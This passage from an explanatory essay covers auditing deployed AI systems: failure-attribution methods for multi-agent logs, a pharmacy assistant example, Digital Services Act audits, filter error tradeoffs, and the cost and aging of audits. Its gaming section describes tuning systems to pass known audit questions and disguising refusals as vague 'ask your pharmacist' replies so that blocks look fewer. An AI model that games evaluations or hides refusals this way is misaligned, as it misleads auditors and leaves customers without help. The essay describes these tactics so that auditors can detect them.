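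Results improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map how each step used earlier ones and then trace suspicious steps forward and backward. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) had one agent draw a similar map and another explore it while checking the original log. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a failed run by their wording.

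| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | All of Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | All of Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically designed systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, one system designed by hand | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors that researchers inserted | | 90.9% |
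| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | | 27.1% |

Long runs are harder to diagnose. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) report that failed runs average 51.6 steps for the hand-designed system and 8.7 for the automatically designed ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of long software engineering failures and came within three steps in 48.7%.

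The 90.9% comes from Who&When Pro, a larger collection. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the cause certain, but the inserted errors can be easy to recognize. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of the collection's agent systems, a simple program could pick out 95% to 100% of the errors by reading each step's reasoning separately, without checking whether a step contradicted an earlier one. The natural failures that Duan and colleagues tested were also longer and offered fewer training examples, so the artificial errors may explain only part of the drop to 27.1%.

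Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs by customer service agents and could confirm a step after which success became impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a test that allows for several views of what went wrong.

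### What the accuracies mean for blame

An accuracy of 72% is useful for deciding which part of a log to read first, but it is a poor basis for blaming a team. Suppose the pharmacy traces 100 failures, of which the router caused ten. A method that identifies the right component 72% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four, would attribute about seven of those ten to the router. It would also attribute about six of the other 90 failures to the router, so other components would have caused nearly half of the router's apparent failures.

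The rule that the earliest error counts also affects who gets the blame. Suppose the router sends a question about three drugs to the small model, the model misses an interaction, and the output check lets the answer through. Correcting any of these errors would have protected the customer, but under the rule the failure counts as the router's. This is reasonable for debugging, because an early fix may prevent the later errors, but it doesn't show that the router's team deserves more blame than the team responsible for catching wrong answers.

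The router may not have made an error. If the estimated cost of a correct answer was $0.60, above the $0.50 limit, the router followed its instructions by using the small model. In that case, the harm came from the limit, and the finance manager who set it does not appear in the log. An auditor therefore has to check the change record before assigning responsibility to a person.

Companies can make tracing easier by keeping better logs. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing their content. This raised the share of correct steps from 20.6% to 48.4% for Sonnet 4, an older model, but only from 46.4% to 48.8% for Opus 5.

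### What outsiders can obtain

Outsiders can rarely carry out the five steps, because companies keep their logs, settings and change records private. The EU's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, gives outsiders access to some of this information from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The pharmacy's assistant would be far too small for these rules to apply.

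| What the company must do | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Assess its risks | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them | Illegal content, fundamental rights and other risks to society, including the influence of moderation systems |
| Pay for an independent audit | Every year | Whether the company met its duties under the Act |
| Report on its moderation | Every six months | Includes the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, by EU language |
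| Explain its decisions to affected users | For most restrictions on content or accounts | The reason, and whether the company used automation |

Auditors get much more information than the public does. The company must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, but it can remove confidential information from the published report. The audit is also too narrow to assess the balance, because the auditor gives an opinion only on whether the company complied with the law. The law requires measures against risks to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, with attention to fundamental rights, so an auditor has to consider wrongful removals as well as missed harms. But the law does not set how many wrongful removals are acceptable to prevent one harm, so two platforms with very different thresholds could both comply.

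The accuracy figures do not show the balance either. The table uses the pharmacy's 100,000 weekly questions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and adds a hypothetical filter from another supplier.

| Filter | Harmful questions missed | Harmless questions blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's filter at 0.8 | 200 | 500 | 99.3% |
| Pharmacy's filter at 0.6 | 100 | 2,500 | 97.4% |
| Another supplier's filter | 600 | 100 | 99.3% |
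| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% |

Two of the filters have the same accuracy, although one misses three times as many harmful questions and the other blocks five times as many harmless ones. Having no filter is more accurate than using the pharmacy's filter at 0.6, because harmful questions are so rare.

Publishing the two kinds of error separately for each tool would help, but outsiders still wouldn't know how much the tools' mistakes overlap or how serious the missed posts were. The Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society, so they could ask for a labeled sample of posts near each threshold.

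### Gaming, cost and age

A company that knows which questions an auditor will ask can tune its components to pass. Xu and Gao show how misleading the results can be, even when nobody intends to cheat. In one of the systems they studied, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on these examples found the error at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without this training lost at most nine.

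The pharmacy's auditor can reduce this problem by drawing questions from recent logs, keeping them secret until the test, and rewording some of them. The auditor can also compare every score with that of a rule that ignores the content. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they studied, so a method that scored 90% might have learned nothing. For the pharmacy's filter, the equivalent rule is to block nothing.

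A team can also make its figures look better by moving the harm to where the auditor does not look. If the filter's team replaced refusals with vague replies such as "ask your pharmacist", recorded blocks would fall, but just as many customers would go without help. An auditor would discover this by following customers to the counter.

A large company can afford this audit. Reading 2,000 questions near the threshold would take about 33 hours at a minute each. *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026) puts a traditional ATAM evaluation at three to four person-weeks and $5,000 to $10,000. In the invented example, customers the assistant turns away already cost the pharmacy $6,000 a week in phone calls. A small company could examine only the filter and its change record.

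AI can also do some of the auditing. Kakran and colleagues had teams of agents write ATAM evaluations in under five minutes for less than $0.50 each. Two of the researchers rated how completely the evaluations covered the risks human experts had found, and the averages for three models ranged from 3.2 to 3.6 out of 5. The agents tended to list trivial risks alongside serious ones, and they worked from tidy summaries instead of a company's real documents. They could draft the pharmacy's list of tradeoff points, but people would still have to decide which matter. To trace failures, Luo and colleagues select the relevant parts of a log before a model reads it. In their main tests, this used 66% to 90% less text than the most accurate alternative and was slightly more accurate.

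An audit can go out of date within weeks. A June 2026 test of Claude Fable 5's biology filter would have been misleading by the end of August, after Anthropic retrained the filter. The pharmacy does not have to repeat the whole audit after each change. If the search team changes the number of passages, the auditor can rerun the tests that involve the search, the router and the output check without remeasuring the filter's exchange rate. If the filter's supplier retrains it, pharmacists need to read a new sample near the threshold. A yearly audit of the whole assistant could look for changes that nobody recorded.
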